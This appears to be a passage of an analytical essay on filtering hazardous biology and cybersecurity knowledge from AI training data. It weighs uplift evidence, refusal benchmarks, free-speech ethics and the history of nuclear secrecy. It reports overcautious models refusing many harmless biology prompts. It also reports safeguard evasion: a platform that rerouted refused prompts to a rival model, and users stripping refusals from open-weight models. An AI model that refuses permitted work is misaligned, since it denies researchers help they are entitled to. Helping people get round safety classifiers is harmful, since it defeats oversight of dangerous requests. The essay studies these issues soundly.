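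Test scores have also risen since the trial. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, against 21.6% for experts. But high scores on that test don't guarantee uplift in a laboratory. The models available to participants in the trial included OpenAI's o3, which had already outperformed 94% of virologists on such questions in early 2025 (METR, 2026). The newer evidence makes the trial's result less reassuring, but only a similar trial with current models could show how much has changed.

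### Scientists who already know the field

Trained users need a different kind of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. All five involved working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

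In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer then built a system that rerouted prompts to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models restricted this work to its weakest models, which the company judged gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

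A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system, which took about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved designing venoms and toxins by computer, largely for medical purposes. One of these researchers asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports.

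Leaving out public facts would probably have changed little in most of these cases. The scientists could already find and understand the literature, and they could paste any paper missing from Claude's training data into the prompt. Much of what they wanted was help with drafting, statistics and programming, and a biology filter would leave those skills largely intact. Filtering also can't remove a new toxin design, because no published document contains it. The first case shows how quickly a determined group can switch to another company's model.

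Leaving a fact out has one advantage over using a classifier, because the fact stays missing no matter who asks. Several of these users hid their location or bought access through resellers, and the bird flu researcher used older, less protected models. If those models had lacked the relevant virology, they would have been less useful for interpreting results and suggesting experiments, at least until the researcher supplied the papers.

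Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such use is. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions of adversary countries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in advanced biology, and that the strongest biological abilities can safely be offered only to trusted users. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), a former US assistant secretary of defense, now at the Council on Strategic Risks, also calls for limiting such tools to trusted researchers.

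Leaving out facts may therefore matter most for people between beginners and experts. A complete beginner may fail at the bench even with perfect advice, and a virologist doesn't need the model's facts. Someone with a year or two of laboratory training might be able to carry out a method but not know which one to choose. The novice trial and Anthropic's cases leave this group largely unexamined.

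### Working out what the filter removed

A model may also infer a missing fact from related text. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated this in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and an unnamed place, labelled "City 50337". A single distance fits any point on a circle around the known city, but several distances together fit only one place, in this case Paris. No training example named Paris, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it.

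The researchers repeated this for five cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. Asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models were right 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about the food eaten there. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 did not work, so the models had apparently made the inference during training. A filter that checks documents one at a time would find nothing to remove, because no single document reveals the city.

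Treutlein and colleagues found that models' ability to infer facts from clues in their training data was unreliable. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge, since that would take much more complex reasoning. They also trained the models only on clues, whereas in a normal corpus the clues are scattered among irrelevant text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two, and models have become far stronger since.

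Current models can also fill gaps in their knowledge by reasoning when they answer, with help from a search tool. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models why a soap-like plant compound is good at breaking open human cells in patient samples, which makes microbes easier to detect. They chose the question partly because little has been published about the mechanism. Most of the models reasoned their way to a plausible explanation, which the two researchers think is probably correct. This suggests that a model can work out an answer that nobody has clearly written down, but it is only weak evidence about hazardous facts, because the test used one harmless question and the models had papers to read.

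To prevent such inferences, a developer would have to remove the clues too. Treutlein and colleagues say that clues might remain in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, for example. Students and hospital laboratories need those descriptions, so a filter that tried to block every inference would soon remove much of ordinary biology.

### When another model will answer

Uplift also depends on which other models a person can use. If a rival's model contains the same knowledge, the user can switch to it, so one developer's omission does little to reduce harm.

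Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured how readily different models answer questions about biology. Their benchmark has 542 prompts, written by 15 specialists with doctorates and sorted into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance: a narrow set of the most dangerous topics | 249 | leave out of training data, and refuse general users |
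| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | answer verified scientists only |
| Related biology: harmless questions, some close to a dangerous topic | 144 | always answer |

The test covered 52 models, with ten attempts at every prompt. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the prompts in the first two tiers, and no open-weight model refused as many as half of them. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive, answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and trying five more models raised the total only to 388. A user who starts with DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore gains little by trying others.

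Marshall and colleagues didn't grade the answers for accuracy, but SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones. In the test by Constantinides and Quick, Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered it, one of them for five cents, and scored between 60% and 85%. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 75%.

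If open-weight developers keep the knowledge in their models, a closed developer that leaves it out may delay access by only a few months. Leaving it out of an open-weight model is more useful, because users can remove the model's refusals, but older models that contain the knowledge remain in circulation.

Each developer can justify leaving nothing out by pointing to rivals whose models still provide the same facts. But if they all reason that way, the knowledge stays available everywhere, even if every one of them would have preferred a common rule. Permissive rivals are therefore a strong reason not to expect much from one company acting alone, but a weaker argument against a standard that most developers share.

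### What honest users lose

Overcautious models already get in the way of ordinary research. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by LatchBio, a company that sells software to biologists, quotes a bioengineer who says of using leading models that "my daily experience is one of frustration". BioTIER's third tier measures overcaution more broadly, with 144 prompts that a model should answer.

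Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of them. The main exceptions were the Claude models that refused the most dangerous prompts. They mostly went wrong on harmless questions close to a dangerous topic, rather than on biology in general. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) add scores for newer models:

| Model | High-risk prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
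|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |

Even after its improvement, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to answer more than four in ten of the harmless prompts. However, the trade-off between refusing high-risk prompts and answering harmless ones isn't fixed. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro increased its refusals of high-risk prompts from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points.

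These scores measure how often a model refuses, not how much it knows. The graders, which are language models, check whether a response contains the kind of information the user asked for. They count a confident error as an answer and a vague generality as a refusal. A filtered model could score well on harmless prompts while giving the liver specialist false information about hepatitis B. To measure the downside of omission, researchers would need to grade the accuracy of filtered and unfiltered models' answers to questions like those in the third tier.

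Refusals are also easier to correct than gaps in training data. Claude Opus 5.5's score on harmless prompts rose by 19 points in a week, and SecureBio traces the change to the blocks around the model rather than the model itself. A developer who had filtered too much out of the training data would have to discover the gap, then train the model further or supply the missing texts through a search tool.

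### Models that write software

In computer security, leaving out facts about attacks could harm people who never ask about anything dangerous. To write a safe program, a programmer has to know how someone might attack it. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. A model trained without descriptions of such attacks might leave a key in an app's code because that is the easiest way to make the app work. The customer would see a working app and have no reason to suspect a problem.

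A developer could reply that a model would still learn safe habits if it trained on well-written code and textbooks about secure programming, and only working attack tools were left out. That would probably prevent the most familiar mistakes. But a rule learned without its reason is hard to apply to an unfamiliar program, and checking someone else's code for weaknesses requires imagining how an attacker would use them. Researchers could test this directly with the modular models of Roland and colleagues, by having the same model write programs with its cybersecurity module on and off and counting the flaws.

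Leaving out public facts could also prevent more harm in cybersecurity than in biology, because a software attack requires no laboratory skill. Anthropic found individuals using Claude to run campaigns against many victims that would have needed several skilled operators a year earlier. But the knowledge that helps attackers find weaknesses also helps programmers fix them, so a developer considering removing it has to weigh the attacks this might prevent against the insecure code the model might then write for other users.

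## The ethical arguments for open knowledge and for withholding it

Evidence about uplift can show how much harm an omission might prevent, but whether that justifies a less knowledgeable model depends on why open knowledge matters and who has a claim to it. Philosophers developed most of the arguments about this with publication in mind. The arguments need some adjustment before they apply to models, because people can still read a published paper that a developer leaves out of a training corpus.

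### Mill's case for free discussion

John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument for free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Scanlon’s “A Theory of Freedom of Expression”* list his grounds. An authority that silences an opinion may be suppressing the truth, or part of a truth that people would reach only by arguing. Even if the accepted view is correct, people who never hear it challenged hold it as a prejudice they can't defend, and it may eventually stop influencing what they do.

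Mill was mainly concerned with opinions that the authorities thought false. A developer that filters biology has nearly the opposite worry, that a text's contents are true and would work. Mill's point about partial truths applies better, because published findings are often wrong or incomplete, and scientists discover this by comparing them. A second study of microRNA in hepatitis B might contradict the first, and the liver specialist can't learn this from a model trained on neither.

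Mill made an exception to free speech for occasions that make the words dangerous. He would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would let the state punish someone who said the same to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A developer can take account of the occasion when a model answers, but a training filter removes a paper for every user. Mill's exception therefore supports limits on particular uses more than it supports leaving papers out of training.

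According to the lecture notes, Mill's argument has two weaknesses. Mill assumes that free speech tends to spread useful truths, which may not hold for military secrets. He also values free speech largely for its results, so other results, such as security, can outweigh it.

### Scanlon and the nerve-gas recipe

In *A theory of freedom of expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon looks for a firmer basis for free expression, starting from the listener instead of the speaker. He argues that a government is legitimate only if citizens could accept its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such citizens decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on, so they could not hand those decisions to the state.

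From this Scanlon derives the "Millian Principle", which rules out two justifications for legal restrictions on expression. The first is that the audience would be harmed by coming to believe something false. The second is that the audience would become convinced that a harmful act was worth doing. The principle protects a pamphlet that urges people to break the law, even if some readers then break it.

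Scanlon thinks the state may restrict some technical instructions. He imagines an inventor who hates humanity and discovers a simple way for anyone to make nerve gas in a kitchen. He thinks the state may stop this man from handing out the recipe, just as it may stop him from handing out the gas, because the recipe gives people who already want to kill a means of doing so without giving anyone a reason to kill.

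Giving someone a reason to act is sometimes hard to distinguish from giving them the means. In an example from the MIT notes, a person tells a would-be robber that a certain bank has lax security. This information is a reason to choose that bank and also helps the robber carry out the robbery.

Most of what a biology filter aims to remove is a means in Scanlon's sense, since a laboratory method could help someone start an epidemic but wouldn't persuade anyone to do it. But the same science can also inform an argument. A voter deciding whether laboratories need stricter rules has to know roughly how hard it is to make a virus more dangerous, and a model trained without virology may mislead her. Arguments tend to rely on broad facts, while carrying out a plan tends to require precise details, so Scanlon's exception covers the details much better. The filters tested so far don't make this distinction.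 O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise subjects, not instructions, and it removed encyclopedia entries along with methods.

Scanlon's principle also applies to the state's justification for a restriction, not to the text itself. Suppose a government wants to withhold from AI models a report on safety failures at virus laboratories. The principle allows the government to argue that the report would help a thief get in, but not that readers might conclude the laboratories should close. Even where the principle allows a restriction, Scanlon expects the state to weigh the value of the expression against other goods, keep access to the means of expression fair, and respect other rights.

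The principle limits what states may command, so it doesn't directly apply to a company that filters by choice, but it does suggest a condition for such filtering. According to the MIT notes, Scanlon leaves room for people to accept protection from false information, perhaps only if they truly consent and can review the arrangement. By analogy, users who know that a model lacks some virology, and can look elsewhere, are still relying on their own judgment. If nobody has told them about the gap, they are relying on the developer's judgment instead.

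Godfrey-Smith (2026), who uses Scanlon's essay in his own account of tolerance, says that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. In *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, Scanlon (2011) describes a constitutional right to free speech as a limit on government policy that is necessary to protect certain important values. He adds that even people who believe in the right disagree about how to understand those values. On this view, judging an ordered omission requires first asking which values it threatens.

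### Openness as a means of defence

Supporters of open science make the more practical argument that when everyone can examine a piece of knowledge, people find its errors sooner and can defend themselves better. *thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a 1989 essay in which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz applied this argument even to military technology. Engineers make progress by trial and error, which he thought secrecy slowed, so an open society should end up with better technology than a secretive rival.

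Kantrowitz also distrusted the people who decide what is secret. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he argues that many insiders owe their power to classified information, so they naturally see publication as a danger. The staff who design a developer's filter may have no such motive, but outsiders can't tell whether the filter removed the right material. The developer could publish what it removed, but that would give attackers a list of the material it considers most dangerous.

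Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information that people need for public decisions, which is narrower than access to everything. Citizens who are deciding whether to fund research on dangerous viruses need to know what it might lead to and how often laboratories have accidents, but they don't need a working protocol. Someone still has to judge which details the public doesn't need, and that person will probably be an insider.

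The claim about defence is plausible in biology, since people who design vaccines and track outbreaks use much of the same science as an attacker would, and they far outnumber attackers. But their numbers may not be enough, because they have to prepare for many methods of attack when an attacker needs only one that works, and a virus can spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. Openness probably favours defence for some facts and not for others.

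### Who has a right to learn

Critics of filtering sometimes appeal to a "right to learn". They might mean that people have a right to learn from models, that developers have a right to train on lawful material, or that the model itself has a claim to knowledge.

People who want to learn have a strong claim against anyone who tries to stop them from reading, and both US free-speech law and international human-rights law give that claim some protection. Their claim that a particular company's model should explain a paper to them is weaker. A medical school doesn't wrong its students by leaving a topic out of its lectures, as long as they can still use the library. The second claim becomes stronger as people come to use models in place of libraries. A small clinic that can't afford journal subscriptions, or a student who doesn't read English well, may have no other practical way to learn what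 a paper found.

Developers' right to train is a question of copyright. On 1 September 2026, the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI in the lawsuits that The New York Times, book authors and other publishers have brought in a New York court. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces the statement. The department argues that copying articles to train a model is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges decide whether a use is fair by considering its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on its market.

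The department contrasts the purpose of a newspaper article, which is to inform or entertain readers, with that of OpenAI's copying, which is to build a model that can respond to all sorts of requests. It adds that only the largest companies might be able to pay for licences, and that slowing the American AI industry would threaten national security. Its argument covers only training, and it accepts that a model's output might infringe copyright if it reconstructs an article. The filing is advice to the court, which is free to reject it.

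Facts are less restricted than articles. The department quotes *Feist* (1991), in which the Supreme Court wrote that copyright "encourages others to build freely upon the ideas and information conveyed" by a work. The court held that a publisher could copy the names and numbers from a rival's telephone directory. The findings in the hepatitis paper are free to use in the same way.

Neither fair use nor the rule that nobody can own a fact settles whether a developer should include a hazardous fact in training data. Fair use permits a developer to copy a text but doesn't require it to, and a fact that nobody owns may still be dangerous to spread. Even if the court rejected the department's argument, OpenAI could buy a licence for a paper that it ought to leave out. An old government report on weapons may be free of copyright and more dangerous than anything in a newspaper. Copyright protects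 authors' interest in their work, but the people at risk from a hazardous fact are usually third parties who neither wrote nor read it.

A model could have its own claim to knowledge only if it had interests. Douglas and Savulescu, in *Synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge* (2010), discuss a similar puzzle about engineered organisms that resemble machines. They argue that moral status comes from characteristics such as sentience, self-consciousness and rationality, not from being alive. They assumed that computers had no interests, which more people would dispute today. But even a model with interests might have no interest in knowing virology. The complaint also applies less naturally to pretraining filters than to unlearning, because no model exists yet when the developer chooses the data, whereas unlearning removes knowledge from a model that already has it.

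### The case for withholding

Douglas and Savulescu begin their article with an imaginary biologist who has found a cheap way to make synthetic viruses on outdated equipment. Publishing the method could bring new treatments to poor countries, but terrorist groups have the same equipment. Douglas and Savulescu think ethicists should be able to help her decide, but that most would not know what to say.

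One answer is that knowledge is valuable in itself, so she should publish and leave its uses to others. Douglas and Savulescu reply that this would work only if the value of knowledge outweighed every possible harm, and that no one could reasonably think so of knowledge that made it cheap and easy to destroy humanity. *Great Expectations* similarly argues that, in a real dispute over two bird flu studies, appeals to scientific freedom were not enough to defeat a proposal to censor them. These arguments show that knowledge can be too dangerous to spread, but they do not establish how dangerous it has to be.

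Another answer is that only the attacker is responsible for an attack. Douglas and Savulescu reply that even if the biologist would not be to blame for what a terrorist did with her method, the likely attack could still make it wrong to publish. A developer might likewise say, truthfully, that its model learned only what anyone could read and that the attacker chose to misuse it. That settles at most who is to blame, and the developer would still have to ask whether it should have included the material.

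An argument for withholding facts already in print has to be about spreading them further. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* defines the dual-use problem to include wider dissemination of existing knowledge as well as new discoveries. In 2010, Douglas and Savulescu expected dangerous findings in biology to come out as "a trickle of mainstream scientific publications" that a fanatic could piece together. The fanatic would have had to do that work alone then. A model trained on the whole literature can now do much of it, so its developer may have a reason for caution that no editor of a single paper had.

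Bostrom describes two opposing responses but doesn't say which approach is best. One is to give up the automatic admiration for truth-seeking and ask which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or even impede. Outsiders would have to take part in these decisions, because scholars tend to favour their own fields. The other response is to accept that some truths do harm but keep a firm commitment to free inquiry, on the grounds that people are better off with it. He also points out that people can sometimes reduce a risk by putting less effort into spreading information, rather than by suppressing it. Voluntary omission is closer to this than to a ban, since the paper stays in print.

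In Bostrom's view, perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness is itself an information hazard, which he calls a norm hazard. If people allow convenient exceptions, they may weaken a valuable but fragile habit of seeking and reporting the truth. Filters on AI models could create this hazard, because once a company has shown that it can remove virology from a model, a government may ask it to remove a subject that is merely embarrassing.

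It is also unclear who should decide what to withhold. Selgelid, in *A tale of two studies* (2007), argues that some research should stay unpublished, but that scientists are not in a position to know which. He also doesn't trust governments to balance the competing interests alone. AI developers have no obvious advantage over either group. They usually know less about virology than virologists and less about terrorists than intelligence agencies, and they have a commercial interest in the decision.

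### The unilateralist's curse

A group of well-meaning people may release too much information even if none of them is biased, because when any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who have accidentally created a dangerous virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

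Their model has N people considering the same action, which has a true value V. A negative V means that the action does more harm than good. Each person estimates V with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the chance that one person mistakenly acts on a harmful idea is

a = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of the N people does so is

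A = 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could share their information, take a vote or follow an existing law. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimate before acting, because a person whose decision makes a difference must be the most optimistic in the group and so has probably overestimated the value of acting. In one version of the model, someone in a group of two should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and someone in a group of four only if it exceeds 1.

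For AI developers, the action is training a model on hazardous material and releasing it. If ten companies each decide alone, the most permissive will tend to determine what the public can get. An open-weight release is particularly serious because nobody can reverse it. Bostrom and colleagues expect the problem to be milder when people can undo the action. The owner of a closed model, for example, can withdraw it.

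It might seem that the curse no longer matters once a fact is in print, because somebody has already acted. The model gives a more complicated answer. If publication has already done most of the harm, then V for training on the paper will be closer to zero, say −0.1 instead of −1. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 58% to 95%, because a slightly harmful action is easy to mistake for a beneficial one. But the expected loss, which is that chance multiplied by the harm, falls from 0.58 to about 0.10. Mistakes become more common and much less costly. (This assumes that the developers' errors stay the same size, although they might judge a small risk more accurately.)

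Some published facts, though, do little harm because they are buried in thousands of papers and few people would ever use them. A model that knew them could do much more harm. For these facts, V might still be well below zero, and the curse would apply to AI developers almost as it did to the scientists. The curse weakens most once a capable open-weight model has the knowledge, because a developer who then abstains out of respect for the others' judgment no longer prevents much harm.

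Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse can also work in reverse, when any member of a group can block something good, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. If all developers shared a list of forbidden papers and any one company or agency could add to it, the most pessimistic would decide what it contained, and the list would grow too long. Requiring a majority for each entry would help.

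Conformity also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many acts of defiance have been valuable, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to those documents would probably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest widening the vote to include outsiders as one solution. For AI filters, that would mean consulting people who use models, such as doctors and biologists, as well as the companies that can release them.

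### An expected-value test

One way to compare the harm that an omission prevents with its costs is to estimate both. The expected number of deaths that a filter avoids each year is

p × q × s × (1 − r) × H

Here p is the yearly chance of the kind of catastrophe the filter is meant to prevent, and H is the number of deaths such a catastrophe would cause. The share of the risk that involves the model is q. The filter reduces that part of the risk by a fraction s, but attackers who turn to other models, books or experts cancel out a fraction r of the reduction.

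The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, q is 0.2, s is 0.5 and H is 10 million. The table gives the result for two values of r.

| Calculation | r = 0.8 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year, p × H | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths involving the model, × q | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths the filter would avoid if attackers had no other route, × s | 100 | 100 |
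| Deaths avoided after attackers turn to other routes, × (1 − r) | 20 | 80 |

The same filter saves four times as many lives in the column where attackers have few alternatives. r might be high for a fact that several open-weight models already explain well, and low for one that is scattered through specialist papers and that no available model has put together.

The term q should stand for the risk from all attackers who would use the model, whether or not they need it. If q stood only for the risk that would disappear without the model, it would already allow for attackers who would have found another route, and multiplying by (1 − r) would subtract them twice. Likewise, s should include only what the filter adds to the developer's other safeguards. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, cite a comparable condition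 from the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for experiments on people. Researchers may put lives at risk only if the benefits are sufficient and they can't get them by safer means. If checking users' identities would prevent the same attacks, a filter adds no protection that would justify what honest users lose.

The main harm from filtering is lost research. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year. If each year of filtering delayed the treatment by an hour and three-quarters, we would lose about 20 lives, which cancels out the benefit in the first column. A delay of about seven hours would cancel out the 80 lives in the second column. A broad filter that hinders many biologists could easily cause that much delay, but a narrow one might cause none, since researchers can still read the missing papers or put them in a prompt.

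Lost trust is harder to measure. If patients learn that a company has secretly removed part of a model's medical knowledge, they may doubt even the model's accurate advice about vaccines. A developer could limit this loss of trust by announcing which subjects it leaves out.

The result also depends heavily on p and H, which nobody knows well. If the catastrophe could kill a billion people, the filter would avoid 2,000 expected deaths a year in the first column instead of 20. If p were one in a million, it would avoid 0.2. Bostrom argues that a risk to humanity's survival can deserve serious concern even if it is very unlikely and remote, because so much is at stake. But this reasoning could justify almost any filter if someone can describe a terrible enough outcome. The formula can't give a reliable total for most facts, but it is more useful for comparing two filters, because p and H are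 often the same for both and cancel out.

When the numbers are this uncertain, much depends on the burden of proof. Douglas and Savulescu distinguish three tests for deciding whether to permit research. A precautionary test permits it only if there is no serious risk of harm, a harm-benefit test only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, and a proactionary test as long as there is no clear and immediate risk of misuse. With the invented figures, a precautionary test would probably favour the filter in both columns, and a proactionary test in neither. Douglas and Savulescu warn that if people tend to exaggerate the risks of knowledge, even the harm-benefit test may hold back too much science.

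### Rights that a sum leaves out

Some philosophers would reject this calculation whatever its result. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes the view, which it traces to Scanlon's 1972 essay, that free speech is a side-constraint on the state, meaning a limit the state must respect while pursuing its goals rather than one more factor to weigh. The US Supreme Court took a similar position in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty. According to the MIT notes, the Court refused to weigh the harms and benefits of speech case by case because the First Amendment already reflects a judgment that protecting speech is worth it.

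Adding up benefits and harms also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, proposes eight principles for judging experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and weighing benefits against risks is only one of them. His principle of justice concerns whether the burdens fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, and whether anyone compensates them. Under his principle of democracy, policy should reflect the public's own values and attitudes to risk. If a filter slows work on liver disease, patients with that disease bear the harm while everyone shares a small gain in safety, and an unelected company has made that choice for them.

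Someone can accept much of this and still defend the calculation. Scanlon himself lets the state restrict a nerve-gas recipe, so even a strict theory of free speech permits weighing when the information is a technical means of mass killing. Most published science that a filter might catch is much less dangerous than that recipe, and the calculation protects openness in these cases because it counts the research that a filter would disrupt. A side-constraint on the state also doesn't forbid a company to decide what its own model learns, although this reply is weaker if a few companies supply almost everyone and all use the same filter. Selgelid's principles can govern how the company decides, for instance by requiring it to consult the patients and researchers who would lose most.

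The objection still holds for texts that might persuade people. Suppose a government calculated that removing the history of accidents at virus laboratories from every model would save lives, because voters would then keep funding vaccine research. Under Scanlon's principle, the government could not order the removal on those grounds, even if the calculation was right.

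## Secrecy laws that reach science already published

Scientists and governments have tried harder to keep nuclear physics secret than any other science, so its history offers some evidence of what withholding achieves. The effort began in the 1930s, when a few physicists asked their colleagues not to publish. After the Second World War, Congress passed a law that can make even a private person's own ideas about nuclear weapons secret.

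### Physicists who held back their own results

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists doubted that his chain reaction would work and disliked secrecy in science.

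In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms could be split. If each split released enough neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms and cause a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered Leo Szilard's call for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, which to Fermi meant playing down a remote possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

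By mid-March, the Columbia physicists had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friends asked physicists abroad to join them in delaying publication. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Fermi reluctantly agreed to wait, and leading British physicists promised their support.

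The scheme failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join. Joliot believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose credit and funding for their work on nuclear power. They also expected copies to reach Germany anyway, and an inaccurate press report had suggested that the Americans were already publishing. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began official research.

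This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one group's decision settled the matter for everyone. But besides judging publication to be safer than the others did, Joliot's group also didn't trust its competitors to stay silent, a problem that AI developers share.

American physicists began to withhold results again in 1940. Szilard held back his paper on reactors and asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but kept the result secret after a senior colleague asked him to. Szilard then persuaded a Princeton physicist to delay a paper that, without the physicist realising it, pointed to an easier route to a bomb. A few weeks later, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route because they had not seen the connection either.

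The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee, without government involvement, to read papers on fission before journals printed them. It let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a small number of researchers, promising the authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. The committee worked because its members understood the subject better than some authors did. People who design filters for AI training data need similar expertise, since even a paper's author may not recognize its significance.

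### Did the secret measurement mislead Germany?

The best-known argument that this secrecy mattered concerns Fermi's carbon measurement. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. German physicists tested graphite, a form of carbon, and concluded that it absorbed too many. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information* (2002), also thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently.

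Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this account in *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations* (2025). They argue that the German decision was reasonable because the graphite available to the physicists was too impure to work. American industry could make purer graphite from a raw material that Germany lacked. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, EPJ, reports that Fermi's own tests in January 1941 were just as discouraging, and that the Americans succeeded only after finding a better source later that year.

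If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's paper could have shown the Germans that graphite was worth pursuing, but it could not have given them graphite pure enough to work. It might still have encouraged them to look for a purer supply, so the secrecy may have helped a little. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project but may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

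### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An early draft restricted only related technical information and left basic science free. Quist explains that the two were hard to separate, so the final version controlled nearly everything. Some scientists thought the effort hopeless. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a manuscript by nine young physicists on the futility of scientific secrecy. The manuscript soon became a test of what they were allowed to say.

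The Act created a category called Restricted Data. The present version, from 1954, defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The category also covers the production of special nuclear material, meaning the kinds of uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and the use of that material to produce energy. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* notes that the category excludes information the government has formally removed from it.

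Information that fits this definition is Restricted Data as soon as it exists, so lawyers call it "born classified". Presidential orders govern most other secrets, and under those orders information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. They also generally apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, whereas the Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. Quist points out that private researchers could produce Restricted Data and then be forbidden to possess it because they lack a security clearance.

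The Act therefore binds people who have never worked for the government or seen a secret document. They may have an idea, but they may not share it without authorisation if they have reason to believe that it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) quotes a brief in which government lawyers explained that Congress wanted officials to have time to assess an important discovery before it spread.

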